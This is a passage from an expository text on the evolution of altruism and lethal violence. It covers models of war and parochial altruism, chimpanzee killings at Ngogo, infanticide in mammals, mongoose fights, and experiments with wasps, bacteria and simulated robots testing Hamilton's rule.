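An individual's interest merges completely with its group's when r is 1. This would have been the case if one group had contained only altruists and the other none, because there would have been no selection within groups. The cells of an animal's body come close to an r of 1 because they carry almost the same genes. When a skin cell dies protecting the rest, the body's sperm or eggs can still pass on those genes. In human bands r is far lower, so biologists have looked for a process strong enough to favour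 altruism at low values of r, and the main candidate is war.

### A simulation of altruism and war

Darwin suggested that tribes with more courageous and faithful members would defeat other tribes. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated this idea on a computer with 20 groups, each with 26 members of one generation. One hypothetical gene makes its bearer altruistic or not. Another makes its bearer either parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial fight. Each generation goes through the following steps.

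1. Each group meets another. The chance that the meeting is hostile is one minus the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members.
2. In a peaceful meeting, each tolerant member gains 0.001 units of payoff for every tolerant member of the other group, or at most 0.026.
3. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. War kills 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger side wins, the losers also lose a fraction of their survivors equal to 2.5 times that difference, and the winners' offspring take the vacant places. Otherwise the war is a draw.
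4. Within each group, every altruist pays 0.01 to produce 0.02, which all 26 members share.
5. Members mate at random within their group and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. A quarter of the new generation then moves to other groups.

The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15 per cent of people were altruists and about 15 per cent were parochial. In the warlike state, both figures were about 85 per cent, three quarters of meetings were hostile, and war killed 3.6 per cent of the population each generation. The population sometimes switched between the two in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

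Neither parochialism nor altruism would have spread without the other. Hostile people who won't fight give up the gains from peaceful exchange and get nothing in return, while tolerant altruists make sacrifices for benefits that others share equally. At most points in the simulation, a person who became a parochial altruist would have lost more than the 0.01 that an ordinary altruist gives up, even allowing for the better chance of victory. Fighters who kill harm themselves as well as their victims, but unlike Hamilton's spite, this doesn't require negative relatedness, because the fighters' own group gains from it.

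In Choi and Bowles's model, the severity of defeat strongly affects how common parochial altruists become. If 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other are fighters, a victory for the stronger side eliminates the whole losing group, since 2.5 times the difference of 0.4 is 1. Choi and Bowles found that parochial altruists became more common as losing groups suffered heavier civilian losses, and rarer as group size or migration increased. How much everyday altruists gave up, and how much others gained, made little difference.

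The link between altruism and violence is partly an assumption, because the model doesn't allow a selfish man to fight for land or wives. Choi and Bowles also say there is no evidence that the two genes exist. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that it is unclear whether such models reflect people's preferences in real conflicts.

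### Was prehistoric war deadly enough?

Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, replaced the simulation with a formula and real data. The formula gives the largest cost, c*, that an altruistic trait can impose on its bearer and still spread:

c* = 2kλ[F/(1 − F) + 1/n]

- k is the chance that a group fights a decisive war in a given generation. The losing group disappears, and the winning group doubles in size and splits in two.
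- λ measures how steeply a group's chance of winning rises with its share of altruists.
- F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, which was 0.36 in the example of the two groups of ten.
- n is the number of people of one generation in a group, so 1/n is the altruist's own share of the benefit.

This is Price's equation rearranged, with war as the only way altruists help their group. Groups lose half their wars on average, so k is twice the fraction of all deaths that war causes.

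Bowles collected that fraction from 15 archaeological entries, some covering many sites, and from studies of eight hunter-gatherer populations that anthropologists had observed or reconstructed. The average was 14 per cent for each kind of evidence. The figures ranged from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46 per cent at a burial ground in Nubia, though the figure at a neighbouring Nubian site was 3 per cent.

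For three Aboriginal populations in and near Arnhem Land in northern Australia, Bowles had both death rates and a local estimate of F, 0.040. With λ set at 2, the formula gives these results:

| Population | Share of deaths due to war | c* if n = 26 | c* in very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 0.207 | 0.133 | 0.069 |
| Tiwi | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Anbara | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.015 |

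These costs are substantial. Without competition between groups, a cost of 0.03 would cut the share of altruists in a group from 90 to 10 per cent in 150 generations.

### Disputes over the estimates

Bowles lists several possible errors in the death rates, some of which would make them too high and others too low. Mobile foragers often didn't bury their dead, and archaeologists may be more likely to publish graves that show violence. A skeleton also rarely shows whether the killer came from another group. But many violent deaths leave no trace on bone. When US Army surgeons treated soldiers for arrow wounds in the nineteenth century, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

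Anthropologists also disagree about which killings count as war. Bowles counts ambushes and revenge murders if a coalition from one group attacks a member of another. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal incidents in 21 mobile forager societies. Lone individuals were responsible for more than half, and nearly two thirds arose from accidents, disputes between families, executions within the group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. Most of the incidents were homicides rather than war. Glowacki notes in *Myths About the Evolution of War* that the dispute is especially heated because many people assume it has implications for human nature today.

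Bowles's argument depends less on the death rate from war than the attention it gets suggests. Bowles considers a warrior who has a 20 per cent chance of dying in a war his side wins, while everyone on a losing side dies anyway. Being a warrior then lowers fitness by 0.2 times the share of deaths due to war, or 0.028 at the average rate. The largest fitness loss that selection can sustain, c*, is proportional to the same share. Halving the death rate therefore halves both, which weakens the effect of war on selection but doesn't change which trait war favours. The death rate decides the outcome only for traits that also lower fitness in peacetime.

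Whether warriors spread or die out depends on λ and F. With the Arnhem Land value of F and λ at 2, c* is about 3.2 times the warrior's cost in groups of 26 and 1.7 times in very large groups. Bowles concedes that there is no way to measure λ for hunter-gatherers. A value of 2 isn't extreme, since a group with ten percentage points fewer altruists than its opponent would expect only 1.5 times the opponent's mortality. But if λ were 1, warriors in very large groups would die out.

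Estimates of F, the genetic differentiation between groups, depend on which populations researchers compare. Bowles's 18 estimates for hunter-gatherers have a median of 0.075, and most compare different language groups. In 2011 Kevin Langergraber and colleagues reported lower values from a sample chosen to avoid problems with the earlier estimates, and found that human groups were no more genetically different from one another than chimpanzee groups are. If that is right, war between genetically distinct groups can't by itself explain why people cooperate so much more widely than chimpanzees do. Bowles claims only that war could have favoured costly altruism, and adds that his model applies more strongly to behaviour people learn from one another, because groups differ more in culture than in genes.

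### Belligerence and bravery

Choi and Bowles argued that favouritism towards close kin did not explain their result, because their groups were large and people moved and mated at random. In *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*, Lehmann and Feldman (2008) solved a similar model with algebra to test how much relatedness mattered. Their model has infinitely many groups and two separate traits in young men. Belligerence makes a man's group more likely to attack another, and bravery makes it more likely to win. Belligerence always reduces a man's chance of getting a place to breed, but bravery reduces it only if there is a battle.

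Both traits could spread in groups with as many as 50 adults of each sex if only one young person in ten migrated. Setting relatedness to zero greatly reduced the selection for belligerence. Even when migrants move at random, most people in such a model stay where they were born, so group members share more ancestors with one another than with outsiders. A correction published in 2009 concerns how Lehmann and Feldman calculated relatedness, so the comparison with zero relatedness deserves more weight than the exact limits on group size and migration.

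Selection on bravery was at least twice as strong as selection on belligerence, because bravery helps in defence as well as attack. Two kinds of gain from conquest could favour either trait. In the first, the victorious men replace the defeated men and mate with the women of the conquered group. In the second, women from the winning side take over the conquered territory and the men gain no extra mates. A man who risks his life in the second case gains only through his female relatives, so selection wouldn't favour the risk without relatedness.

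In Lehmann and Feldman's model, a father's genes determine how his sons behave. They estimate that selection on bravery could fall by as much as half if the sons' own genes determined it. Their result also depends on the victors moving into defeated groups, so that they avoid competing with one another at home. Lehmann (2011), in *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, found that selection on both traits is weaker if the victors take resources home instead.

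Later models make a single warlike nature look less likely. In *Evolution of warfare by resource raiding favors polymorphism in belligerence and bravery*, Mullon and Lehmann modelled groups that raid others for the food they have produced, and found that selection favours a mixture of types rather than a single level of belligerence and of bravery. Raiding also may not be a sacrifice. According to *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* (2017), studies of raids by foragers and chimpanzees support the assumption that raiders pursue their own fitness. If so, selection can favour raiding even without competition between groups.

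### Conflict inside the family and the genome

A family has no single interest in war if the best level of bravery for a son depends on whether his own genes or his father's control it. Micheletti, Ruxton and Gardner (2017), in *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare*, reworked Lehmann and Feldman's model to calculate the best levels of belligerence and bravery for each party. In the model, the best levels for parents were always higher than those for their son, because the son bears the risk. The best levels were also higher for fathers than for mothers if women moved between groups more often than men, as geneticists think they did in early human populations. A father would then have more relatives in the local group than a mother who had married into it.

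The same conflict exists inside the son's cells. He has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. If women move between groups more than men do, the copies from his father are more likely than those from his mother to be shared by the men fighting beside him. Selection therefore favours more belligerence and bravery through the paternal copies than through the maternal ones.

Micheletti and colleagues derive a testable prediction from this. Some genes are imprinted, meaning a cell uses the copy from one parent and silences the other. When the paternal and maternal copies of a gene affect fitness in opposite directions, selection should end with one of them silent. Genes that promote belligerence should work only when they come from the father, and genes that inhibit it only when they come from the mother. A man who lost his father's copy of a promoting gene would be abnormally submissive,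 while losing his mother's would have no effect. Two working copies would make him abnormally aggressive, beyond the level that benefits either parent's genes. The resulting violence would serve no one's genetic success, which counts against explaining every killing by that one goal. Researchers have not yet identified the genes.

House mice provide a firmer example. A stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype disables sperm that lack it, so a male with one copy typically passes it to 90 per cent or more of his offspring instead of half. Males with two copies die as embryos or are sterile. The t haplotype spreads even though it harms the animals that carry it, until the losses from death and sterility balance its advantage in transmission.

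### Whose goal would it be?

Suppose a young man can die holding off raiders and so save some of his half-brothers, his father's sons by another wife. The half-brothers are not related to his mother. Each party's genetic success would require a different number of lives saved:

| Whose success counts | Half-brothers the death must save |
|---|---|
| The group, counting every member equally | More than 1 |
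| The father | More than 1 |
| The son's genes from his father | More than 2 |
| The son as a whole | More than 4 |
| The son's genes from his mother | No number is enough |
| The mother | No number is enough |

Every row follows from one rule of selection, so the selection reading still holds. But anyone who explains the son's behaviour by a single goal has to choose a row. Berglas's answer, that the genes are what count, doesn't determine which one, because the son's own genes appear in two conflicting rows.

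Biologists often treat an organism as an agent with a goal, and explain its traits as means to that goal. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that this makes sense only if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits work together towards one overall goal. A hawk's eyes, wings and talons all help it catch prey. A male mouse with a t haplotype lacks this unity, because one part of its genome destroys sperm that the rest of its body has evolved to produce. Biologists therefore can't assume that an animal has unity of purpose just because selection shaped it.

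Ordinary reproduction largely merges the interests of genes with those of the organism. When each of a parent's two copies of a gene has the same chance of entering a sperm or egg, neither can normally gain except by helping the body leave more offspring or by helping relatives that carry duplicates. An individual's interest merges with its group's for the same reason when there is no competition within the group. This makes the organism a better candidate than the gene for the unit with a single goal. A honeybee colony is also a fair candidate, since its workers destroy one another's eggs and so limit competition inside the hive. A human band is a poor candidate because F, the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, is only 0.04 to 0.08, which leaves more than nine tenths of the variation within groups.

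Even within an organism, genes are least united in how the animal treats its relatives, which is where the one-goal claim most needs them to share an interest. Genes from the mother and father gain equally when an animal finds food or escapes a predator. Their interests conflict when it helps or harms relatives on only one side of its family, as happens in many of the rescues and killings that the claim is meant to explain.

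## Field observation: killing and helping among wild mammals

Hamilton's rule implies that killers should mostly spare relatives, attack when the risk to themselves is low, and end up with more surviving offspring than if they had held back. Field researchers can check this by recording who kills whom and what happens to the killers afterwards. They have done so most thoroughly with chimpanzees, which typically live in communities of about 50 and defend a territory against their neighbours. Females usually move to another community in adolescence while males stay, so a male has more relatives inside his community than outside.

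### Killings across chimpanzee communities

Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, pooled records from 18 communities of chimpanzees and four of bonobos, a closely related ape. They listed 152 killings by chimpanzees. Observers saw 58, inferred 41 from evidence such as a body with many bite wounds, and suspected 53, for example because a healthy animal had vanished. The researchers left the suspected killings out of most calculations. The other 99 amount to about one every four years per community.

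Wilson and colleagues used these records to compare two explanations. The adaptive explanation is that killing evolved in chimpanzees because it brought killers more land, food or mates. The human-disturbance explanation is that killing is a by-product of aggression that people make worse by clearing forest, hunting, spreading disease or feeding the animals, as researchers at some sites once did.

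| | Adaptive explanation | Human-disturbance explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Mainly males | No prediction | 92% male |
| Victims | Mainly males and young infants | No prediction | 73% male; males and infants most at risk |
| Victim's community | Mainly a different one | No prediction | A different one in 62 of 99 cases |
| Odds | Victims heavily outnumbered | No prediction | Typically 8 to 1 in attacks between communities |
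| Trend over time | None | Rising | None |
| Feeding and other disturbance | No effect | More killing | No clear effect |

Chimpanzees mostly killed members of other communities, and they usually attacked when they outnumbered their victims. If they had mostly killed members of their own community or attacked at even odds, that would have counted against the adaptive explanation. The bias against outsiders is also stronger than it looks, because chimpanzees can attack their own companions on any day but seldom meet outsiders. At Kanyawara in Uganda, researchers recorded contact with another community on only 1.9 per cent of the days they followed the animals. If that figure held everywhere, a day of contact with outsiders would be more than 80 times as likely to end in a killing as a day among companions.

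This evidence is also consistent with human disturbance, since people could make chimpanzees kill more often without changing whom they kill. To separate the explanations, Wilson and colleagues examined why some communities killed more than others, fitting 16 statistical models to the number of killings in each. The best model used only the number of adult males and the population density, and the data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as a model with three measures of human impact. Each additional male was associated with about 8 per cent more killings. The highest rate was at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where nobody has fed the chimpanzees and the forest is relatively undisturbed. There were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site that people have modified most.

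Critics in ProSocial World's *Chimpanzee violence explained* reject this conclusion. They describe a population that lives among farmers, raids crops and suffers poaching, and argue that its behaviour is a response to that history. The objection has some merit, because Wilson and colleagues measured disturbance by adding up five ratings that were only weakly correlated with one another. Bossou is also a poor test, because its community has few adult males, so the adaptive explanation would predict little killing there. But the critics still need to explain why chimpanzees killed most often at Ngogo.

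The link between killing rates and the number of males and population density is also uncertain. When Wilson and colleagues left out Ngogo, only density still had a clear effect, and when they added the suspected killings or the bonobos, only the number of males did. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* later reported that the Rekambo community in Gabon killed 0.8 outsiders a year, more than any other long-studied community except Ngogo, even though Rekambo had only seven or eight adult males and a low density. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reported that killings at Taï in Ivory Coast were rare even when the population was denser than it is now. Communities differ in food, ancestry, size and history, and 18 are too few to show which difference matters. The evidence about whom chimpanzees kill is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why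 some communities kill more.

### What the killers gained at Ngogo

Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they took over that area, expanding their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 per cent. John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler reported the expansion in 2010. Land is the most obvious benefit in an adaptive explanation of the killings. But selection favours killing only if the extra land leads to more offspring, which took longer to establish.

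Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before the expansion with a three-year period that began eight months after it, to allow for pregnancy.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance of an infant dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Offspring surviving to age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

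This result is good evidence for the selection reading because it could easily have gone the other way. Wood and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations for the rise in births. After adjusting for the females' ages, the yearly chance of giving birth was still about 2.3 times as high after the expansion, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 4.0. Mothers conceive again sooner after losing an infant, but infant deaths had fallen, so they don't explain the rise. The share of trees in fruit had not increased.

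Even so, the evidence comes from one community before and after one event, with no comparison group. A 22 per cent gain in land seems small beside a doubling of births and a fivefold drop in infant deaths, and the earlier years may have been unusually bad. Wood and colleagues suggest that weakened neighbours may also have killed fewer Ngogo infants, which would be a benefit of the killings separate from extra food.

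It is also unclear whether each killer benefited. Males carried out nearly all the attacks, and males of the community fathered all its infants, so the males as a group gained. But a male who stayed at home could also father infants on the new land. Watts and Mitani point out in *Boundary Patrols and Intergroup Encounters in Wild Chimpanzees* that patrolling takes time and energy and carries some risk, which may tempt each male to leave it to the others. A rise in the community's births can't show whether selection within the group favours patrollers, so researchers would have to compare the number of infants fathered by frequent patrollers and by shirkers.

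### The Ngogo community splits

The community grew to about 200 chimpanzees and then split. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026), its Western and Central clusters began avoiding each other in 2015. Several adult males who may have linked the clusters had died the year before, and the male hierarchy was changing. By 2018 the clusters had become separate groups, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central. Over the next six years, Western chimpanzees killed seven adult males and 17 infants from the Central group. By April 2026 the Central group's death toll had reached 28, with no known deaths on the Western side, according to a Reuters report in Prothom Alo, *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026).

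The victims had groomed, fed and patrolled with their killers for years. If they were also close kin, the killings could count against an explanation by natural selection. The killers were probably not attacking their own offspring. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) reports that the last infant with parents from both sides was conceived in March 2015, about three years before the killings began. The adult victims could still have included half-brothers or cousins of the attackers. Michael Wilson, who led the 2014 comparison, told Mongabay that kinship within the new groups may have influenced the alliances. Comparing the attackers' DNA with the victims' would show how closely they were related.

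The smaller Western group did most of the attacking, although larger groups normally win (Arizona State University, *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'*, 2026). However, an attacker's risk depends on the numbers at the scene rather than total group size, and the Western group was more cohesive. One evening in 2019, a Western patrol of about 13 found a Central male called Basie, and ten of them attacked him (Larson, *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'*, 2026). The Western group has since overtaken the Central group in numbers and territory.

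Nobody knows why the community split. Mitani suggested to Reuters that the chimpanzees may have grown too numerous. If so, the births that followed the earlier killings contributed to the later killings, and some males who had fought together for the land later fought each other for it.

After the attack on Basie, a 53-year-old male called BF helped him walk slowly back towards the centre of their territory and stayed with him through the night. In the morning Basie was nearly lifeless, and BF was holding out a hand as if he wanted Basie to follow. The two had been close for more than a decade. Selection could favour such attachments if friends usually repay help, even though Basie could no longer do so.

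Observers can't see what BF or the attackers wanted, and field researchers can seldom vary what a chimpanzee stands to gain from an attack. The Ngogo records therefore support an explanation based on selection, but not one based on the animals' motives.

### Infanticide

Chimpanzees that kill infants from other groups remove future rivals. In many other mammals, a male kills infants in the group he has just joined. *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates* describes how the primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy observed this among langur monkeys at Abu in India. Bachelor males tried to overthrow the single male living with a troop of females. Whenever one succeeded, nursing infants soon disappeared, and a few times Hrdy or a local informant saw the newcomer kill one.

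Hrdy proposed that the killings save the newcomer time. A nursing mother is slow to conceive again, and the newcomer may not hold the troop for long. Suppose he can expect to hold it for two years, and a mother would otherwise nurse for another 18 months. Killing her infant gives him most of those two years to father one of his own and protect it. The dead infant is unlikely to be related to him, so its death barely reduces his inclusive fitness. The mother loses an offspring and the troop gains nothing, so this is a clear case of conflict between individual and group interests.

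If Hrdy was right, infanticide should be most common where a few males father most of the young but soon lose their position. Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard tested this in 2014 by comparing 260 mammal species. *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion* summarises their finding that infanticide is common in these species, especially where groups have many females per male. Lukas and Huchard also found that promiscuity protects infants, which makes sense if a male gains nothing by killing an infant that may be his own. Such comparisons can miss infanticide because it is rare and quick, so a species without any records may be one that few people have watched.

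Single cases can show the sequence of events more directly. Knörnschild, Ueberschaer and colleagues (2011), in *Sexually Selected Infanticide in a Polygynous Bat*, watched a male attack the pups of two females in his harem until one pup died. He then mated with its mother. Observers have also seen a female killer whale help her adult son kill an unrelated infant. If he then fathered a calf with the victim's mother, his own mother would gain a grandchild, so genetic success could explain both her help to her son and her part in the killing.

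Females also kill infants. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog* cites a separate study in which Lukas and Huchard found reports of this in 89 of 289 mammal species. The killers seem mainly to be protecting food or other resources for their own young. High relatedness within the group did not necessarily protect infants, which contradicts the simple prediction that killers spare kin. The killings could still be consistent with Hamilton's rule if the killers gained enough. This is plausible because relatives who live together often compete for the same resources, but confirming it would require measuring the gain.

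A male langur could behave as Hrdy described without understanding paternity, because a tendency to attack infants whose mothers he has never mated with would usually produce the same behavior. Researchers have begun to trace the brain circuits behind such attacks in mice.

### Mongoose battles that females start

Banded mongooses cooperate closely and fight often. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* describes a Ugandan population of 10 to 12 groups, each with about 20 adults. The females of a group usually give birth on the same night. Males help guard the newborn pups at the den and later escort them while they learn to forage. Groups also fight their neighbours over territory, sometimes to the death.

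Groups of banded mongooses fight each other more often when females are ready to mate. *The dynamics of social cohesion in response to simulated intergroup conflict* gives a rate of 2.9 encounters a week for each group when its females are in oestrus and 0.8 at other times. The timing alone doesn't show which sex starts the fights, since males might be guarding their mates or looking for new ones. In 2020 Rufus Johnstone, Michael Cant and colleagues used long-term records to show that females start the encounters and mate with enemy males during the fighting, while their own group's males suffer most of the harm.

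Females can gain a good deal from mating outside their group, where many potential mates are relatives. *Adjustment of costly extra-group paternity according to inbreeding risk* found that pups with outside fathers were heavier when they left the den and more likely to survive to 90 days. But a male risks injury or death in the battle and may afterwards help raise pups fathered by the other side.

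The records of mongoose fights fit selection acting on individuals. They count against the idea that mongooses fight for the good of the group, which predicts battles when the group as a whole stands to gain. Selection on individuals would have had trouble explaining the fights if males had started them and females had benefited. Johnstone and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which a few members can draw the whole group into a fight. When those members escape most of the harm, selection can favour fighting so severe that it lowers the average fitness of the population. The review *Intergroup conflict* describes similar individuals in other species, who start or escalate conflicts and may gain more or risk less than the rest of their group.

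Mongooses also provide some evidence against the as-if reading. *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* found that losing groups were more likely to turn a contest violent when they had many males, regardless of how many the winners had. An animal trying to maximise its genetic success should instead compare its own side's strength with the enemy's before fighting. Mongooses may not do this because assessing a rival group takes too long just before a fight. Selection may have favoured the rule "attack if we are many" because it worked well enough, though it sometimes leads a group into a battle it will lose.

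### How much killing varies between species

All mammals are products of natural selection, but most rarely kill their own kind. In 2016 José María Gómez and colleagues compiled causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and found lethal violence within the species in about 40 per cent of them. They estimated that such violence causes about 0.3 per cent of mammal deaths overall, but caused about 2 per cent of human deaths when our species originated. Knowing that an animal evolved to spread its genes is therefore almost no help in predicting how violent it will be, unless one also knows how it lives.

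Gómez and colleagues found that closely related species tend to have similar rates of lethal violence, and that rates are higher in social and territorial species. The similarity between related species is some evidence that dispositions to kill are inherited, because its absence would have counted against that. But it doesn't show that selection maintains the killing in each species, because related species also share diets and ways of living, and may keep an ancestor's traits for a long time.

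Aggression is more than one trait. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, compared five kinds of aggression in 100 primate species. Ancestry had a stronger effect on killing, especially of adults, than on mild aggression. The two seem to have evolved largely separately, so frequent mild aggression in a species does not imply frequent killing.

Closely related apes can also differ sharply in how often they kill. In 92 years of combined observation of bonobos, Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing, compared with about 21 expected at the average chimpanzee rate. The difference between bonobos and eastern chimpanzees was statistically significant, but bonobos did not differ significantly from western chimpanzees, which kill less than eastern ones. They think the food supply of bonobos and western chimpanzees lets them stay in larger parties, so attackers rarely find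 a victim alone. This fits the prediction that killing depends on low risk to the attackers, although the populations differ in many other ways.

Mountain gorillas fit this pattern less well. *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* (Rosenbaum, Vecellio and Stoinski, 2016) reports three cases in which whole groups attacked an outside male. Researchers had never seen this until about a quarter of the population came to live in large groups with three or more males. These gorillas eat plants, defend no territory and compete little for food. Adult males might have been keeping a rival from the females, and mothers might have feared for their infants. But juveniles and females with no infant to protect also joined in, which Rosenbaum and colleagues found harder to explain.

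## Experiments with wasps, bacteria, robots and mice

Field researchers cannot control relatedness, costs and benefits, and these often vary together, as when relatives who live side by side also compete for food. In the laboratory, researchers can set each quantity separately before they measure behaviour, so they can fairly test whether Hamilton's rule holds.

### Wasp soldiers that spare their sisters

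*Copidosoma floridanum* is a wasp about a millimetre long that lays its eggs in the eggs of moths. Each wasp egg divides into more than a thousand genetically identical embryos inside the growing caterpillar. Most of them eat the caterpillar and become adult wasps. In female broods, a few dozen instead become soldiers, which have fighting jaws and attack competitors. Soldiers never reproduce, and they die once their sisters have finished eating the caterpillar. Female wasps often lay in a host that already contains another brood, so the wasps a soldier meets may range from full siblings to unrelated wasps.

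In 2004 researchers in the United States and Britain used this to vary relatedness. They dyed masses of about 500 embryos, injected one mass into each caterpillar that held a female brood, and dissected the caterpillars a day later. Soldiers that had bitten the injected embryos had dye in their guts. As a control, the researchers injected dyed tissue from another caterpillar.

| Injected tissue | Relatedness to soldiers | Caterpillars | Share with at least one dyed soldier |
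|---|---|---|---|
| Sisters | about 0.75 | 40 | 12% |
| Brothers | about 0.25 | 31 | 52% |
| Unrelated females (Georgia) | about 0 | 40 | 68% |
| Unrelated females (Wisconsin) | about 0 | 30 | 76% |
| Unrelated males (Wisconsin) | about 0 | 31 | 77% |
| Caterpillar tissue | none | 31 | 7% |

All the injected broods would have eaten about the same amount, so competition for food can't explain why soldiers spared their sisters. The researchers then made food scarcer by starving some caterpillars for two days. These caterpillars produced an average of 485 adult wasps instead of 1,206, but the soldiers hardly changed their behaviour. They attacked brothers in 50 per cent of starved caterpillars and 52 per cent of well-fed ones, and sisters in 12 per cent of starved caterpillars and 18 per cent of well-fed ones.

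This is good evidence for the selection reading, but it fits the as-if reading less well. Suppose food is so short that each sister killed allows one more of the soldier's own clone-mates to survive. Clone-mates have an r of 1 and sisters 0.75, so each death raises the soldier's inclusive fitness by 0.25. A soldier that maximised inclusive fitness would then attack its sisters too, unless fighting cancelled the gain. Soldiers seem instead to recognise relatives by a membrane around the embryos, however much food there is.

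Three members of the same team later tested smaller differences in relatedness. In *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* (2014), Dunn, Dunn and colleagues offered soldiers siblings from crosses within one strain or between two strains. Theory suggested that soldiers would be more aggressive towards less related siblings, but they were more aggressive towards the closer relatives. Soldiers may therefore be able to use the membrane to tell a sister from a stranger, but not to detect smaller differences in relatedness reliably.

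Attacks on brothers may even serve the brothers' genetic interests. A few males can fertilise all the females in a brood, and the rest mostly compete with their own clone-mates. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male* (2019) presents a model in which both sexes do best when the soldiers kill about 94 to 98 per cent of the males. Field counts agree well with the model.

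### Bacteria that poison their neighbours

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can infect people, makes toxins that kill other strains but not its own. Producing them slows growth, and a cell probably has to burst to release them. The killing is spiteful, in that it harms both killer and victim, but it leaves more room and food for the killer's clone-mates. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (2015), a review, explains why selection should favor such toxins most at intermediate relatedness. There must be enough relatives nearby to benefit, but also other strains to kill.

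Inglis, Gardner and colleagues (2009), in *Spite and virulence in the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, tested when selection favours toxin production, and found that toxin-makers outgrew a sensitive strain unless they started out very rare. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, saw the same pattern in six replicates at each of six starting frequencies. A mutant that couldn't make the toxin had no significant advantage over the sensitive strain, so the toxin was responsible for the toxin-makers' advantage.

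The 2011 team then varied relatedness and competition separately. Each population began with equal numbers of toxin-makers and sensitive bacteria, spread over six tubes. For high relatedness, each tube received only one strain, and for intermediate relatedness each received both. To make competition global, the researchers pooled the tubes before picking bacteria for the next round, so tubes with more growth contributed more. To make it local, they sampled each tube separately, which removed that advantage. They repeated this for five rounds, with six replicates of each combination.

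| | Global competition | Local competition |
|---|---|---|
| One strain per tube | Sensitive strain took over every population | No significant change |
| Both strains in each tube | Toxin-makers increased | Toxin-makers increased |

Both factors had a statistically significant effect, but relatedness had the larger one. The team's mathematical model helps to explain this. Suppose that making the toxin reduces a cell's own growth by a fraction c and a sensitive neighbour's growth by a fraction k, and that each tube starts with two randomly chosen cells. If competition is entirely local, toxin-makers spread whenever k is greater than c. If competition is entirely global, they spread only when pk is greater than c, where p is their share of the whole population. This is because a toxin-maker then competes mainly with cells in other tubes, which grow more slowly only if toxin-makers are common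 there too. If c is 1 per cent and k is 10 per cent, toxin-makers always spread under local competition but must exceed a tenth of the population to spread under global competition. They made up half the population at the start of the experiment, so they could increase under either kind of competition.

In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin and colleagues had used almost the same design to study helping in this species. The bacteria release iron-gathering molecules that any nearby cell can use. High relatedness and global competition favoured bacteria that released these molecules, while intermediate relatedness and local competition favoured those that did not. The same conditions that promote sharing iron therefore work against poisoning, as expected if a single rule governed both.

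Bacteria can also both help and harm. In *An experimental study of strong reciprocity in bacteria* (2014), Inglis, West and Buckling tested bacteria that shared iron and poisoned those that didn't. Helping and harming are separate traits in these cells, and the cooperative punishers could invade a population of cheats only when the two traits were tightly linked genetically. Without such linkage, theory predicts that bacteria that share iron but leave the punishing to others will outcompete the punishers.

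### Robots that evolved to share

Even in bacteria, measuring b and c precisely is hard. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided the problem by simulating small wheeled robots and choosing both values themselves. Eight robots had a minute to push eight food items to a white wall. A robot that succeeded either kept the reward, worth c, or gave it up so that the other seven could divide a reward worth b.

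Each robot's controller was a small artificial neural network. Six sensors detected nearby objects and the colour of the walls. Three outputs set the speeds of the two wheels and determined whether the robot shared food. The strengths of the network's connections depended on 33 "genes". The genes' values were random at first, so the robots shared about half of the food.

Each population had 200 groups of eight robots. After each generation, the computer gave every robot points for food it had kept and for food others had shared with it. Robots with more points were more likely to pass on their genes, with occasional mutations. To set relatedness, Waibel and colleagues filled the groups with different mixtures of clones. Eight copies of one robot gave an r of 1, and seven copies plus one unrelated robot gave about 0.75. They combined five values of r with five ratios of c to b, and ran each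 of the 25 combinations 20 times, for 500 generations per run.

As Hamilton's rule predicts, sharing spread whenever r was greater than c/b and nearly disappeared when r was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing stayed near its starting level on average but varied widely between populations, because only chance was changing it.

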